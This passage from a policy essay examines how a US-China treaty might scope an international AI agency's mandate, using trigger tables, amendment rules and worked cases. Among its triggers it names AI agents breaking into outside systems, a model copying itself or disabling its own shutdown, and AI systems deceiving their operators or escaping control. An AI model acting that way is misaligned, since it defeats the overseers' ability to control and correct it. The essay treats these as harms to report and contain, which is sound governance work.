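| Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Developer plans a training run above an agreed number of operations | Its government notifies the agency |
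| Model gives a person with little training substantial help towards a biological or chemical weapon | The government tests it to a common standard and shares the result |
| Model completes an attack on a defended network without help | The same |
| AI agent enters an outside computer system without instructions to do so | The government reports it within five days |
| Model copies itself to another machine, or disables its own shutdown, against instructions | The government reports it within five days |

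Five days is the period that the EU code gives companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

### Changing the text and settling its meaning

The list of harms should be hard to change, and the annex should be easy to change. The Chemical Weapons Convention has rules of both kinds. An ordinary amendment fails if a single member votes against it. A technical change to the annexes passes if no member objects within 90 days, and goes to a vote of the members if one does.

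Even the easier way to amend the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex is slow. More than two years passed between the Salisbury attack and the day the new Novichok entries took effect. Open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by only about half a year, so an AI annex updated that slowly would always describe old models. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical staff could change a computing threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council, with the United States and China as its first members, approved it. The thirty-day limit is worth copying because an emergency rule would then stay in force only if both governments wanted it.

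Someone must also interpret the mandate. In the 1996 opinion, the judges repeated that each organ determines its own jurisdiction, at least initially. If the treaty names nobody else, the agency's own staff will interpret the limits on their work. The International Court of Justice is an unlikely alternative, since neither the United States nor China accepts its general jurisdiction.

A panel of four lawyers, two chosen by each government, might be acceptable to both. The agency could act in a disputed case only if three of them agreed, including at least one from each side. A government might dispute everything to block reports, so the treaty could forbid disputes over scope whenever an event plainly matches a trigger in the annex. The panel would then deal only with events that nobody had foreseen.

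### Five events

The table applies the sample clause to five events.

| Event | Agency's role | Deciding provision |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents break into outside systems | Receives a report | Annex, under 1(c) |
| A model helps someone with a pathogen | Common tests of the model | Annex, under 1(a) |
| A deepfake causes a panic | None | No match in paragraph 1 |
| AI runs an election influence campaign | None | Paragraph 4 |
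| A chatbot discusses a banned political subject | None | Paragraph 4 |

**AI agents break into outside systems.** The break-in at Hugging Face fell far short of the damage threshold, but Washington would have to report it because it matches a trigger in the annex. Without the annex, OpenAI's lawyers might have argued that the company could "readily stop" its agents, since it could presumably have switched them off once it knew what they were doing. The trigger avoids this argument by describing only the event.

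**A model helps someone with a pathogen.** A chatbot that explains how influenza spreads does not meet the trigger, because textbooks contain the same information. If it guides an amateur through making a dangerous strain, it meets the trigger, and paragraph 4 does not protect the instructions. The agency is concerned with the model, and the clause gives it no power to read the user's conversations, so finding the user is a matter for the police.

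**A deepfake causes a panic.** Suppose a fake video shows a governor announcing that a dam has burst, and 1,200 people die on a crowded bridge as they flee. The deaths exceed the threshold, but the agency still has no role because the harm must also be on the list. Many people would find this hard to defend on the day. If the culprit had broken into the official emergency alert system to spread the video, the break-in would come under 1(b), and the agency would examine how the culprit got in but not the content of the video.

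**AI runs an election influence campaign**, using thousands of automated accounts to argue with voters for months. Paragraph 4 excludes the campaign from the mandate, and paragraph 1 also excludes it if a foreign state is behind it. These exclusions would prevent Washington from using the agency against Chinese propaganda and Beijing from using it against what it calls cognitive warfare.

**A chatbot discusses a banned political subject.** A Chinese company trains its chatbot to refuse questions about Taiwan's independence, and a user persuades it to answer one. Under a literal reading of the clause, the chatbot is now acting outside the direction of the people responsible for it, and if the weights are public the company cannot stop it. An official could therefore describe a political answer as a loss of control. The official would still have to show that the answer could lead to a catastrophe,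 but could easily predict unrest. Paragraph 4 excludes such cases, and the clause needs this exclusion even though its list of harms is closed.

### Large-scale manipulation

The sample clause covers every risk in the European code except manipulation, which the code defines as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs in large populations or among high-stakes decision-makers, by persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. There is a serious case for including it, because a system that could change millions of minds might start a war or end a democracy, and could do more damage than many cyberattacks. Both governments also fear manipulation.

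However, each government fears the other's messages. American and Chinese chemists can agree that a flask contains a nerve agent even if they disagree about politics. But to judge whether a belief is "distorted", an inspector needs a view of what people would otherwise believe, and the two governments would give opposite answers on Taiwan or Xinjiang. Testers could measure a model's persuasiveness without taking sides, for instance by counting how many people change their minds after talking to it. But that measurement would not show what level of persuasiveness is dangerous, and people could use the same ability to sell insurance or encourage vaccination.

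The EU is better placed to handle this because its members share a legislature, a court and a body of rights law. Even there, the code asks companies to assess their own models and does not appoint inspectors to judge particular messages.

A drafter could try to include only part of the problem. There are four obvious ways to divide it.

| Way of defining manipulation | What it would cover | Difficulty |
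|---|---|---|
| By method | Bots that pose as people, hidden automation | Needs no judgment of truth, but covers mostly minor cases and anonymous dissidents |
| By size | Any AI-made falsehood that leads to mass deaths | Someone must decide what was false and whether it caused the deaths |
| By target | Deception of the few officials who control nuclear weapons | Small, but the officials work in secret |
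| By source | AI systems that deceive their own operators or testers | None; paragraph 1(c) already covers it if the operators lose control |

The definition by method has the advantage that a rule requiring bots to identify themselves doesn't favour any opinion. But to enforce the rule, the agency would have to find out who was behind an account, and the Chinese authorities would welcome its help in identifying account holders.

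The definition by target is worth adding. The founders could extend paragraph 1 to anyone who uses AI to deceive the people or warning systems on which a nuclear decision depends, for example by faking a president's voice on a military line. Whether the president gave the order is a question of fact that inspectors could answer without making a political judgment. The addition would also narrow a gap in the Lima statement, which would be satisfied even if a fake had deceived the president who made the decision. Because neither military would say much about how it had detected an attempt, the provision could probably be no more than a duty to warn.

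An escaped AI system that spread propaganda would fall under 1(c), because nobody would be directing it. Paragraph 4 forbids the agency to act *because of* what the system has expressed, so the agency could help contain the system but could not rule on its messages. Mass persuasion directed by people would remain outside the mandate. Governments could still deal with it through their own laws or in other negotiations, but the agency could do little if this turned out to be how AI did its worst damage.

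### Dangers that nobody has listed

A closed list will omit some risks, and the sample clause already does. It does not cover a careless laboratory using AI to design an organism that escapes by accident, because no weapon or uncontrolled AI is involved. It also does not cover a society handing so many decisions to machines over twenty years that it can no longer take them back, because there would be no single event for an agency to investigate.

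Some omissions matter less than they seem, because paragraph 1 describes harms rather than particular technologies. It would cover a new kind of model that helps people make nerve agents from the day the model appeared, as happened with the Novichok agents, and the annex could be updated later. A final entry such as "and comparable dangers" could cover wholly new harms, but governments could read it too broadly. The judges read a similar phrase in the WHO's constitution narrowly, but an AI agency may have no judges. Chinese officials could call social unrest a comparable danger, and an American administration might one day say the same of "woke" models.

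It is safer for the mandate to omit a danger by mistake than to include a subject by mistake. The two governments can quickly add a new danger that frightens them both, as governments did with nuclear accidents after Chernobyl, but either one can veto the removal of a vague phrase that lets in political content. This reasoning assumes that a new danger will frighten both governments and leave them time to act, and neither is certain. A compulsory review of the list of dangers every two years would at least make them consider additions.

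### Budgets, staff and growth

Sceptics also argue that organisations grow regardless of what their founders write, because staff look for new work and governments find it convenient to give new problems to an existing agency. Inspectors at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, for example, used to establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who. In June 2018 the organisation's members voted 82 to 24 to let its staff identify the user as well, and later that year they approved money for the work. Russia objected that this went beyond the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the change went ahead because a large majority wanted it and the budget followed.

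However, the subject remained chemical weapons, and nobody asked the inspectors to cover other weapons, such as landmines. This suggests that a clear subject is more likely to last than a limit on powers. The voting rule also mattered, because an agency that needed the consent of both Washington and Beijing could not have made the same change against the wishes of either.

Donors can also expand an agency's work without a vote on its mandate. Voluntary contributions pay for most of the WHO's work, and donors choose what much of that money supports. A government that wanted an AI agency to study "false information" could offer to fund a team. The founders should therefore forbid voluntary contributions and have the members pay fixed shares, as Scher and colleagues propose. They could also require each budget item to cite the paragraph that authorises it, and end every programme after three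 years unless both governments renew it.

The agency's staff will influence which problems it notices. Biologists and security engineers will tend to find biological and security problems, and a department for information integrity will tend to find bad information. The founders could list the permitted departments in the treaty, but the agency might then struggle to hire for an unforeseen danger.

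These rules would slow expansion but could not prevent it if both governments wanted it. If Washington and Beijing agreed to pay for work on political content, perhaps in exchange for something else, the agency would do it. The only people with a reason to object would be chatbot users, who would have no vote.
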